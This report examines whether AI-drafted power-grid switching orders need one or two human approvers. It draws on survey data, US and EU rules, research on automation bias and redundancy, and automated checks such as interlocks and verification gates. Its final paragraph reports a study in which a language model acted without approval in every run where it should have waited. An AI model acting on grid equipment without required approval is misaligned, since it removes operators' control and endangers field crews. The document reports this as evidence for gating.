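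If both people sign after the same quick reading, the second signature does not help an investigator determine who should have caught the error. Critics argue that such approvers mostly take the blame for faults they had little chance of finding.

### Reviews and error rates in 1998–99

Beare's EPRI-sponsored survey gives a baseline for how utilities reviewed orders when people wrote all of them. The analysis covers 159 operating units of 133 utilities. Of these units, 83 ran transmission, 54 ran distribution and 22 ran both. Control-centre operators prepared the orders at 81% of the units.

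A routine order needed 1.5 signatures on average, though one transmission unit required six. Most utilities also had at least one dispatcher review the order for accuracy and completeness before anyone used it, but apparently did not count this as a formal sign-off. Two people may therefore have read many orders that carried only one signature. A utility that automates drafting could lose this review without changing its written approval rules.

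Reviewers worked mainly from drawings. Line or station diagrams were compulsory at 86% of units, while only 1% required software for checking switching orders.

Beare then looked for practices that went with fewer errors, using a simple rate:

error rate = errors or incidents per year ÷ switching requests per year

Each utility used its own definition of an error, and 120 of the 159 units reported both errors and requests. The comparison left out units with fewer than 365 requests a year because small units produced misleading rates. At a unit with 250 requests a year, one error gives a rate of 0.004, which looks poor, while a year with no errors may just be luck.

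Of the remaining units, Beare selected the 28 with the lowest error rates and the 28 with the highest. Rates ranged from 0 to 1 error per 1,000 requests in the low-error group and from 2.4 to 48 in the high-error group. These rates also include errors in carrying out correct orders, so they do not show what share of written orders were faulty.

The main differences, and two comparisons that showed no reliable difference, were as follows.

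| Practice | Low-error group | High-error group | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation staff must pass an internal certification | 95% | 71% | Yes |
| Control-centre staff must pass one | 85% | 59% | Yes |
| Field operator goes over the work with the dispatcher before starting | 46% | 18% | Yes |
| Field operator uses a set self-check routine at each step | 54% | 21% | Yes |
| Field operator ticks off each step | 79% | 54% | Yes |
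| Order names the field operator | 79% | 54% | Yes |
| Order identifies the steps done by remote control | 96% | 71% | Yes |
| Return-to-service order is as detailed as the removal order | 100% | 81% | Yes |
| Utility keeps the field operator's copy of the order | 50% | 21% | Yes |
| Utility collects reports of near misses | 79% | 54% | Yes |
| Order names its approver | 86% | 64% | No |
| Order states the purpose of the job | 86% | 82% | No |

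Two of these figures differ between the survey's text and its tables. The text gives 28% for self-checking in the high-error group and 90% for remote-control steps in the low-error group. The low-error group also gave its control-centre staff refresher training about every 11 months, compared with 21 in the high-error group. Substation staff in the low-error group had been in their jobs for an average of 15.8 years, compared with 12.2 in the high-error group.

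Most of these practices concern training, record-keeping and care during switching. The closest to two-person review is the conversation before work starts between the field operator and the dispatcher, who know different things. The low-error units were more than twice as likely to require it, which modestly supports having a second person think about the order. The survey offers no such support for the number of signatures, since it mostly reports comparisons where the groups differed reliably and gives none for signatures.

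The result for named approvers is less clear than the "No" in the table suggests. The percentages correspond to 24 of 28 units and 18 of 28. If the groups had the same practice, the chance of a gap at least that large would be about 12% by an exact test, just above the survey's 10% threshold. With groups this small, the survey could easily have missed a real benefit. An order can also have an approver whose name isn't printed on it.

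Stored orders, like AI drafts, give the dispatcher a ready-made text to check. About a third of units reused old or pre-written orders wherever possible and about a third never did. The split was the same in both error groups, so reuse was not associated with more errors. This is only mildly reassuring about AI drafts, because people had written the stored orders and many respondents stressed that dispatchers must check them before each use. A language model can write a new sequence for every request, including one that no crew has ever carried out.

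### Why the survey cannot show cause

EPRI sent the survey to people who had attended its switching-safety conferences and to addresses on industry mailing lists, and utilities chose whether to take part, so the replies may over-represent utilities already interested in the problem. Transmission units outnumbered distribution units by about five to three, which Beare thought was probably the reverse of the industry as a whole.

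Some of the gap between the groups may come from what they counted as an error. In the high-error group, 95% of units treated misoperation of equipment as an error, compared with 71% in the low-error group. A utility that records more kinds of mistake will report a higher rate even if its staff are equally careful.

Errors can also lead utilities to add safeguards. Among units that certified their substation staff, half of those in the high-error group used an oral examination, compared with 5% in the low-error group. Examinations are unlikely to cause switching errors, and Beare suggested that utilities with many errors may have added tests in response. Similarly, if utilities added a second signature after an accident, a survey taken soon afterwards would make second signatures look harmful.

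The statistical threshold was also lenient. Beare accepted a difference as reliable if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and applied this test to dozens of practices. A few of the differences in the table could therefore be accidental. Respondents may also have described their official policy instead of what their staff did. Beare drew no firm conclusions about cause and offered the practices as candidates for further study.

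### What US rules require

No US rule appears to require two people to approve a switching order specifically because AI drafted it. The existing rules predate AI drafting and divide the work between people in other ways.

Under OSHA's rule for electric power work, 29 CFR 1910.269, the employee in charge of a crew may begin the remaining protective steps only after the system operator gives the clearance. Two people therefore take part in every job on a line that a system operator controls. The rule defines a system operator as a qualified employee, so a program cannot fill that role. But it does not require either person to review the written sequence or a second person to approve it.

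The same rule does require at least two employees to be present for certain work on or near parts energised above 600 volts, such as repairing a live line. This requirement has a different purpose, which is to ensure that somebody can help an injured colleague or notice danger in the yard. Routine circuit switching is exempt if the employer can show that site conditions allow one person to do it safely, so federal safety rules do not treat switching as work that always needs two people.

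NERC's reliability standards cover the high-voltage grid but not most local distribution. One of them, PER-003, requires transmission operators to staff the real-time positions that carry out reliability tasks with people who hold a NERC certificate. The certificate is the closest thing to a licence in the control room. It belongs to the person on duty, so the argument that an AI draft has no licence supports making a certified dispatcher responsible for the order. One certified dispatcher is enough to satisfy that argument, and PER-003 does not require a second to approve each order.

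COM-002, another NERC standard, requires three-part communication for spoken operating instructions. The receiver does not have to repeat the instruction word for word, although Snohomish requires this. Three-part communication involves two people but, like any read-back, does not check whether the instruction was right.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is the most direct government guidance on AI in industrial control. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart published it with partner agencies from several countries. The guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends human oversight of AI in operational technology (the computers that monitor and control physical equipment) and safeguards in case the AI fails. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

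That warning is relevant even when a language model only drafts the order and a person makes the decision, because the draft already contains safety decisions, such as which gaps isolate the crew and when to apply the grounds. The guidance therefore supports careful human review, but it does not establish how many reviewers are needed.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output and to stop the system. Any override of a switching order has to come before the field operator starts, because some of the consequences are irreversible.

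The Act also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. In a control room, the software vendor would have to help reviewers stay aware of the bias, and the utility would have to choose capable reviewers.

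Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division does not match the causes of the problem. Over-reliance depends partly on the software's design, which the vendor controls, but also on the organisation that uses it and the staff. For example, a vendor may put a warning on every draft, but dispatchers may still over-rely on the drafts if the utility gives them only two minutes to read each one. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities could easily enforce the awareness duty, because it is hard to prove that bias distorted a particular decision.

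The Act contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, but not for electricity. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Because the verification must be separate, two people signing off on a single reading is not enough, and the requirement comes close to an independent check. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

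The EU AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric identification, and its preamble justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match for the person concerned. Supporters of two approvals can apply the same reasoning to switching orders, since a wrong step can be fatal. However, the lawmakers also considered electricity, as the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in its supply, and they required two people only for biometric identification. The Act sets a minimum, so a utility can require more.

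It is also unclear whether software that drafts switching orders counts as high-risk. The preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but are not needed for the infrastructure to work. A program that blocks dangerous steps seems to fit that description better than one that drafts orders. If regulators agree, the checking software could be subject to stricter rules than the drafting software.

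These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

### What regulators are asking utilities

Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the New York Public Service Commission launched an audit of electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026. According to Utility Dive, the commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, along with their AI policies and procedures. It plans to compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI.

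The commission listed hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness" among its concerns, and warned of consequences for safety and reliability. It also admitted that it was unclear how much New York's utilities used AI. Its examples were outage prediction, estimates of electricity use, spare grid capacity for large customers and the analysis of drone images, none of which involved switching orders.

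New York's order would still cover AI drafting if a utility used it. It defines an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, and a drafted switching order is a recommendation about real equipment. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that utilities must also say whether they use generative AI or older machine learning. The first filings were due within 60 days, in mid-November, and further reports will follow twice a year.

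Arizona opened a broader inquiry six months earlier, with a more favourable view of the technology. The notice, Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026), presents AI as a way to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably. The commission requests information on planning, forecasting, storm response and equipment purchases, and promises a workshop before the end of the year. Participation is voluntary, whereas New York ordered its utilities to report.

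Neither inquiry sets a number of approvers, but New York's could show whether a utility has written down who reviews AI output, because the commission is collecting procedures as well as a list of tools. For switching orders, it would be useful to know whether the reviewers work from the drawings or only from the draft, and whether the utility counts the software as one of its two checks.

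## The case that human approval gives false assurance

The rules described so far allow a utility to require two signatures without measuring how many faulty orders the signers catch. Critics of human oversight expect the signers to catch few. They argue that people check automated work badly and lose the skill to do it, and that a second checker adds less than managers assume. They also argue that the promise of human approval makes it easier to put weak software into service, and that the approver takes the blame when it fails. These arguments come from process plants, nuclear security, courts and aviation, not switching orders, so each needs testing against that task.

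### Checking work that people no longer do

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that these tasks still need the knowledge of someone who runs the plant every day. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching cannot replace practice. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that the plants relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have.

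A dispatcher who has written hundreds of orders may know at a glance that disconnect 203 belongs to Line 2, while one who has only approved drafts would need a reason to look it up. If Bainbridge is right, AI drafting would look safest in its first years, when reviewers still have experience writing orders themselves.

The loss would matter most in a storm. Damage can leave the network model out of date, which makes drafts less reliable just when dispatchers may have to write orders by hand. Bainbridge made the same point about industrial plants, where an operator usually takes over when something has gone wrong and then needs more skill than usual.

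No published study appears to have measured whether dispatchers get worse at writing orders once software drafts them. To preserve operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Units in Beare's survey averaged 3,488 requests a year. A unit with that workload could have people write one order in twenty, which is about 174 a year, or 17 for each of ten dispatchers, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to maintain their skill.

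Her best-known claim is that the person monitoring a computer "has been given an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to confirm that the decisions are good. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. This describes Elia's optimiser well, because no planner can confirm that a plan chosen from millions of combinations is the best available. The claim applies less well to a switching sequence, because a dispatcher can work out the eight essential steps for Line 1 from the diagram and compare them with the draft.

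That comparison uses up much of the time the software saved. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. She concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods they can follow, even if those methods are less efficient. Rule-based software comes closer to meeting this requirement than a language model does.

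Some of her evidence does not apply to reviewing orders. She cites experiments showing that people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, but a dispatcher reading an order is not waiting for something to happen. Two of her other observations are more relevant. Operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, a claim that later experiments on complacency have tested. And people who must write down readings to stay alert can copy the numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer could likewise initial every step of an order without checking it.

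### What a second approver adds

A second approver may not make up for a careless first one. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led to calls for more guards at American nuclear plants. He described three ways extra protection can reduce safety: common-mode errors, shirking and overcompensation.

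Adding components can raise the risk of a common-mode error, which disables all of them at once. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains this with Sagan's example of an aircraft, where each added engine makes it less likely that every engine will stop but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. When guards are added, the equivalent danger is a recruit who works for the attackers. A second approver brings no danger of that size. The nearest equivalent is a reviewer who wrongly changes a sound order, and Bonneville limits that risk by forbidding changes after approval.

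Norman (2004) argues in *With safety and security, more can be less* that extra safeguards help only if they are truly independent. His example is the DC-10 airliner, whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage, so a single accident cut them all. In fault (c), a second signature from somebody who uses the same network model likewise adds no protection, and it can do harm only if somebody relies on it.

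Shirking means that people take less care when they know that others are checking too. Norman mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Switches had apparently been installed upside down. He suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason, but one crash is not enough evidence that fewer people would have found the fault.

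Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tested how far Sagan's conclusion depends on his numbers. Sagan's illustration gives a lone guard a 75% chance of success and takes 15 percentage points from every guard for each colleague added. By the sixth guard, nobody does anything. Bunn kept the idea but varied the size and form of the loss. If each person succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

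combined success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is each person's chance and n is the number of people. Bunn's assumptions then give these results for small groups:

| Effect of each added colleague on everyone's chance | One person | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 15 percentage points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 83% |
| Falls to 85% of its previous value | 75% | 87% | 90% |
| Falls to 95% of its previous value | 75% | 92% | 97% |
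| Rises by a fifth, from a low start | 10% | 23% | 37% |

Even on Sagan's assumptions, two people do better than one, and performance starts to decline with the third. For shirking alone to make two approvers worse than one, each person's chance of catching a fault would have to drop from 75% to below 50%. A smaller drop can be enough if the two also tend to miss the same faults. In the extreme case, where they miss exactly the same faults, two approvers at 60% catch only 60% between them, which is worse than one careful approver at 75%. The case against a second signature therefore depends heavily on whether reviewers miss the same faults, a question that experiments on pairs address.

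Ghaffarzadegan reached a similar result by simulating a guard force. Shirking alone wasted effort but did not reduce security. When attackers had also infiltrated the force, shirking made security decline more steeply. The simulation used assumed values throughout, and approvers are not infiltrators, so it supports the logic of the argument but gives no estimate for control rooms.

Overcompensation means taking more risk because a safeguard exists. Norman's example is a driver who goes faster after putting on a seat belt. A utility might accept shorter notice for outages, or let software draft more complicated orders, because two people will sign. Norman adds that dedicated workers bypass safeguards that delay the job, such as by propping open a locked door. An approver could sign a batch of orders without reading them to keep a crew from waiting. Bunn also warns that an employer may add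 guards by making the existing ones work longer hours, which leaves them tired. A control room short of dispatchers could overwork its second approvers in the same way.

### How approval can excuse weak software

Requiring human checks can affect safety even if the checks are weak, because the requirement can make people more willing to adopt the software. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

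Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches works. An organisation can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if people know when to overrule the software, and most studies suggest that they don't. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. The documents that call for meaningful involvement don't define it, but generally expect reviewers to understand the system and consider all the relevant information. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust a wrong recommendation more. A language model could likewise give a fluent reason for the step that opens 203.

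Green's evidence comes mostly from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will offend again. A judge cannot look up the answer, but a dispatcher can follow Line 1 on the diagram and see that 203 is not on it. Reviewers of switching orders should therefore do better than Green's judges at catching errors that are visible in the drawings. The evidence is mixed even for predictions about people, since staff who screened child-welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors.

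Green's other objection applies however well people check. He argues that a promise of human review lets an agency praise an algorithm for outperforming people and then defend it by saying that people have the final word. He finds a similar contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on criminal sentencing. The court allowed judges to consult a risk score but upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green says there is no reason to use a score that changes nothing. A utility would come close to this contradiction if it justified AI drafting by the hours saved but defended its safety by promising a review as thorough as writing the order.

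### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Its main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

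At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. Less than two weeks after it, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. On Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They misread the situation and crashed within four minutes and twenty seconds, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but news reports focused on the crew.

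Suppose a dispatcher approves a draft that lists 203, and a worker is injured. The utility may discipline the dispatcher for signing the order. But the vendor chose the model, managers decided how many orders each dispatcher had to approve in a shift, and other staff maintained the network records. An inquiry that examined only the dispatcher's approval would leave all of those causes in place.

Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed instead of the operators. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. Its operators could not see the malfunction, and the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry. By that reasoning, a dispatcher has a better defence in fault (c), where the generator is on no drawing, than in fault (b), where the diagram shows the mistake. A dispatcher who had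 time to look would partly deserve the blame for fault (b).

Elish's cases concern public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Recent experiments give her argument some support. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI system were jointly responsible for an error, participants shifted responsibility towards the person, even when that meant blaming themselves. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies her argument to a nurse who must catch a medical chatbot's dangerous advice and takes the blame for missing it.

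Misplaced blame is unfair to approvers, but it does not prove that they fail to catch errors. Better records would help make blame fairer. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) suggests logging what an operator could see when approving a decision. For a switching order, the log could show whether the dispatcher had the station diagram open and for how long.

### Time to think and the right to stop

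Defenders of human approval can reply that switching allows more time for decisions than flying does. The crew of Flight 447 had minutes, while Snohomish asks for 48 hours' notice of an ordinary clearance. Bainbridge herself concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". The problem she described, of people having to take over suddenly, hardly applies to a planned outage, since a dispatcher who doubts a draft can leave the line in service and ask a colleague.

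Advance notice of a switching order helps only if somebody uses the time to review it. In Beare's survey, many field operators received their orders a day ahead, but many others received them only on site. A utility that adopts AI drafting to save labour will also be tempted to shorten the review, as Shenzhen's bureau has done by automating it. Extra time also doesn't make up for a skill that the reviewer never acquired.

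Another reply is that field operators can stop the job. Reclamation requires them to stop if an instruction seems wrong, and seeing the real equipment gives them information that the approvers lack. This makes switching safer than a process in which approval leads straight to action. But this safeguard depends on the field operator noticing the fault, which is hard in fault (b). Sagan's warning about shirking also applies, because a dispatcher who expects the field operator to catch any mistake may read less carefully. There seem to be no published figures on how often field operators stop a job because the written order is wrong.

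### Proof before use

The sceptics still want people involved in decisions. Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. He proposes experiments with lay people to find the obvious problems, then experiments with practitioners, and continued monitoring once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before adoption. For a utility, a state commission could do this. If the evidence is missing, Green would by default keep the algorithm out of the decision.

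He also separates decisions by how much discretion they need. Where fixed rules settle the answer and the software has proved trustworthy, he would rely mostly on it, and he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Putting breakers before disconnects is close to that kind of decision, while choosing which line to open during a wildfire takes more discretion.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the conditions for effective oversight are "yet to be understood". They would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Fatal switching errors are too rare for a single utility to measure that reduction directly, but it could run a trial that includes drafts with known faults and measure the miss rate, the share of faulty drafts that reviewers approve. If a pair of reviewers caught 59 out of 59 faulty drafts,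 the utility could be 95% confident that their miss rate on such faults was below 5%, because a pair that missed 5% would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59. If the pair missed one, the utility would need to test more drafts to reach the same confidence.

Bunn wanted similar evidence from the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage, with independent teams designing the exercises. He acknowledged that guards know when a test is under way, which makes it less realistic. Similarly, dispatchers who know that some drafts contain planted faults would probably read more carefully than usual, so a trial would tend to understate their everyday miss rate. A utility would also have to repeat the trial as dispatchers who learned by writing orders retire.

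## The case for machine checks before human approval

A trial with planted faults would show how many errors reviewers miss, while machine checks could leave them fewer errors to find. Supporters of these checks want software and hardware to reject every order that breaks a fixed rule. For example, whether a disconnect is carrying load depends on the positions of the switches around it, so a computer can determine this equally reliably for every order.

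People would then judge what rules cannot settle. If the crew needs Line 1 isolated but the request names Line 2, an order that correctly isolates Line 2 will pass every technical check. A dispatcher who knows which line has the damaged insulators can catch the mistake. People would also decide on exceptions, such as whether to accept a brief overload to reconnect a hospital.

### Interlocks

An interlock prevents one operation until other equipment is in a safe position. In a common mechanical type, a key stays trapped at breaker 101 while the breaker is closed. Opening the breaker frees the key, which the field operator needs to unlock the handle of disconnect 103. An electrical interlock uses an auxiliary switch that moves with the breaker's contacts and releases a bolt on the disconnect only when the breaker is open.

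If Alder has such interlocks, a field operator who follows an order with fault (a) and tries to open 103 first will find the handle locked. With fault (b), the handle of 203 will be locked too, because its key is still trapped at breaker 201. Interlocks also stop a field operator who skips a line of a correct order, which no check of the written order can do.

An interlock responds only to the equipment connected to it. The factory's generator in fault (c) is not connected, and neither are the portable grounding cables in fault (d), although a permanently installed grounding switch can be connected. An auxiliary switch can also stick and show a closed breaker as open, so someone still has to verify the breaker's position.

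Some interlocks are computer programs, which work only if their data matches the site. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes one that controls 14 train routes through the Belgian station of Namêche. The program loads its checks for each route from a data file, so its safety depends on the file matching the track. A substation's program could fail in the same way if a contractor installed a disconnect and nobody added it to the file.

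### Rules applied one step at a time

A rule checker starts with the recorded position of every switch and works through the order. Before each step, it uses the network model to determine which equipment is live. *Switching Device-Cognizant Sequential Distribution System Restoration* (2020) includes a rule for switches that must not operate while energised. In simplified notation:

move(k, s) ≤ 1 − live(k, s − 1)

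Here move is 1 if switch k operates in step s and 0 otherwise, and live is 1 if either side of the switch has voltage after the previous step. When live is 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the switch cannot operate. The paper also allows only one switching operation per step and requires operators to de-energise manual switches before crews operate them.

In the correct order for Line 1, opening breakers 101 and 111 leaves both sides of 103 dead, so 103 may move. In fault (a), 101 is still closed, so the checker rejects moving 103. It rejects moving 203 in fault (b) for the same reason.

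A second rule is useful if 203 is dead that day. It requires an open, locked and tagged disconnect at every connection between Line 1 and the grid before the dispatcher issues the clearance. Fault (b) breaks this rule because 103 is still closed. A third rule forbids closing a breaker onto equipment with a recorded ground. It catches fault (d) if the order omits removing the grounds, but not if the crew has reported all the cables removed when one is still there.

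Machine checks can eliminate many bad options. *pandapower* (2017), which introduces an open-source program for grid calculations, examines 276 possible switching states of a distribution grid. Of these, 96 would have created a loop or cut off a station, and short-circuit limits ruled out another 100, leaving 80. These were final arrangements, and each would still have needed a safe switching sequence to reach it.

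### Power-flow studies of every intermediate state

An order can comply with all the switching rules and still overload a line. A power-flow study calculates the flow on each line and the voltage at each substation for a given arrangement of switches. *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (Morsy, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) shows why studying only the final arrangement is not enough.

In a test on a grid with five junctions, the plan was to move to a cheaper arrangement by splitting a substation and changing the generators' output. The final arrangement was acceptable, but changing the output before splitting the substation loaded one line to 112% of its rating, and doing the reverse loaded another to 105%. The safe route was to move the generators to an intermediate output that suited both arrangements, split the substation, and then finish adjusting the generators. Sometimes no such intermediate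 output exists, and the grid has to pass through further arrangements.

*A Two-Stage Service Restoration Method for Electric Power Distribution Systems* (2020) applies the same principle to distribution feeders. Its method operates one switch at a time and requires an acceptable power flow after each operation. Operating several switches at once could briefly create a loop that the feeders' protection is not designed for.

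Each study should also include the loss of one more element, because something else may fail while Line 1 is out. Suppose 96 MW flows from Alder to Birch, with 45 MW each on Lines 1 and 2 and 6 MW on a lower-voltage path that can carry 40 MW. When Line 1 opens, about 85 MW flows on Line 2, which can carry 100 MW, and 11 MW on the lower-voltage path, so both are within limits. If Line 2 then trips, all 96 MW shifts to the path rated at 40 MW. This overload would be missed if the study covered only the planned switching.

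An order with ten switching steps on a grid of 186 lines would need roughly 1,860 of these calculations, which is far too many to do by hand but routine for a computer.

Power-flow studies are poor at finding the four faults. The danger in fault (a) is the arc as 103 opens, but the flows afterwards are almost the same as if breaker 101 had opened first. A study reveals fault (b) only if losing Line 2 overloads something or cuts off supply, as it would with the loads above.

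### Rehearsal in study mode

Outage-management software lets a dispatcher rehearse an order on a copy of the network model. In Oracle's *Planned Switching*, the manual for one such product, the rehearsal can start from the switches' current recorded positions or from their normal ones. Before a switch moves, a "Look Ahead" window shows what the step would do, including any loops it would create and the number of critical customers it would affect. The software can also count limit violations before and after each step.

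The software notes whether a step energises or de-energises equipment, or makes or breaks a loop. Opening a disconnect on a dead line does none of these, so the note should be blank. In fault (a), the software would report that opening 103 breaks a loop. That is a clear warning to a dispatcher who knows that 103 is a plain disconnect, but only if they notice it before clicking to continue.

Study mode can also help with fault (d). The software can write the return steps by reversing the isolation steps, including grounds and tags. If someone later edits the isolation steps without updating the return steps, the software displays a warning.

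A rehearsal can go out of date. The software writes a note on each step when the user adds that step, and does not update the note as the order changes. If an engineer edits the network model and the change affects a device in the order, the software blocks execution until somebody verifies the affected steps, but that person can confirm them all with one click. The software also has separate stages for preparing, checking and approving an order, but a user can schedule a checked order without the approval stage.

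Two switching orders can each be correct on their own and still conflict. An order for Line 1 may be safe in the morning but not in the afternoon, when another crew has Line 2 out. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that some companies already simulate their switching beforehand. It proposes a tool that would find such conflicts by replaying all the orders planned for a period, first in the expected sequence and then out of sequence.

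Applied to the Line 1 example, the checks give these results:

| Fault | Interlocks | Rules on the network model | Power-flow studies | Study mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Disconnect before breaker | Block it | Reject it | Miss it | Shows a warning sign |
| (b) 203 instead of 103 | Block it | Reject it | Find it if losing Line 2 causes a violation | Shows the effect on Line 2 |
| (c) Generator missing from the model | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it | Misses it |
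| (d) Grounds left on | Miss portable cables | Reject it if the grounds are on record | Miss it | Can warn if the grounds are on record |

The rule checker does best on the written order, and interlocks add protection in the yard. Fault (c) gets past all three software checks and the interlocks, because the software relies on a model that omits the generator and the interlocks are not connected to the generator.

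### Switching without prior approval

Some switching already happens without human approval. When a tree brings down part of a distribution feeder, a fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) system finds the damaged section and opens the switches around it. It then closes other switches to supply the remaining customers by another route.

SEL, which makes protective relays, describes a case in which two switches along a feeder have no voltage sensors. The sensors before them show healthy voltage and the next one after them does not, so the fault could be anywhere in between. The software isolates the whole stretch and then restores customers beyond it through another switch. A program that drafts switching orders could likewise isolate a larger area when its data is incomplete.

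The largest published record comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), which covers 266 outages in which these systems operated at five US utilities. Trees and other vegetation caused a quarter of the outages, and equipment failures caused 18%. Utilities benefited most on unreliable or vulnerable feeders and where outages did the most economic or public harm. According to the department's summary, the systems reduced the number of customers interrupted by up to 45% and the total minutes of interruption by up to 51%. These are the best results, so a typical feeder may have gained less.

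Carroll EMC, a Georgia cooperative, once needed a full crew to isolate a damaged circuit by hand. T&D World's *Carroll EMC Reduces Outage Duration by 38* reports that the process is now fully automatic and that the cooperative calculated it saved its members about 75 minutes of outage time in 2022.

Utilities limit what automatic restoration systems may do and choose where to use them. Oracle (2021) describes a product that holds its plan for an operator to review if it predicts an overload and, in manual mode, never switches without a review. DISTRIBUTECH's *National Grid's implementation of fault location isolation & service restoration (FLISR)* (2025) reports that 20% of National Grid's Massachusetts customers are on feeders with automatic restoration.

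This record shows that software can usefully operate switches without human approval when the task is narrow and delay leaves customers without power. It is weaker evidence for doing the same in planned line work. Automatic restoration operates remotely controlled switches but does not establish that a line is safe to touch, so repair crews still need a clearance. The published figures also measure how long customers were without power, not whether the switching endangered anyone.

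### A verification gate for language models

Rojas and colleagues, who want engineering software to do a language model's calculations, add a similar safeguard called a verification gate. It checks each result before the operator sees it. The result passes only if

error in condition i ≤ tolerance for condition i, for every i from 1 to m

where m is the number of conditions. Some conditions concern the grid, such as whether voltages are within limits. Others compare the numbers in the language model's answer with those the engineering programs calculated. If the result fails, the system may try again a limited number of times. After that, it has to report the failure and its cause instead of giving an unverified answer, a response that the paper calls safe failure.

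For a switching order, the conditions would be the rules and power-flow studies already described. If a draft opened 103 before 101, the gate would return it to the language model with the reason. The draft would need to be in a format that software can read, like the plans in Chehade and Zhu's wildfire study.

Tests support leaving the calculations to engineering software. Rojas and colleagues gave three recent language models a grid with 118 junctions. Working alone, the models misestimated the flow on each line by an average of 54 to 99 MW. When they called a power-flow program, the average error was below 0.003 MW. In the separate repair test, the agent, which could run simulations and try again, fully repaired 17 of 39 faulty grids. A language model with one attempt and no simulator repaired three. The comparison does not separate the benefit of the simulator from that of the extra attempts.

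*From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (Hu, Zhao and Yue, 2025) describes a similar loop for scheduling generators. The software sent errors back to the language model for up to five rounds of repair and succeeded on all the test scenarios.

A gate can also limit a language model's actions. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, put one between language models and a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. The gate blocked every unapproved action in 1,416 test runs. Without it, one of the same models acted without approval in all 45 runs where it should have waited.

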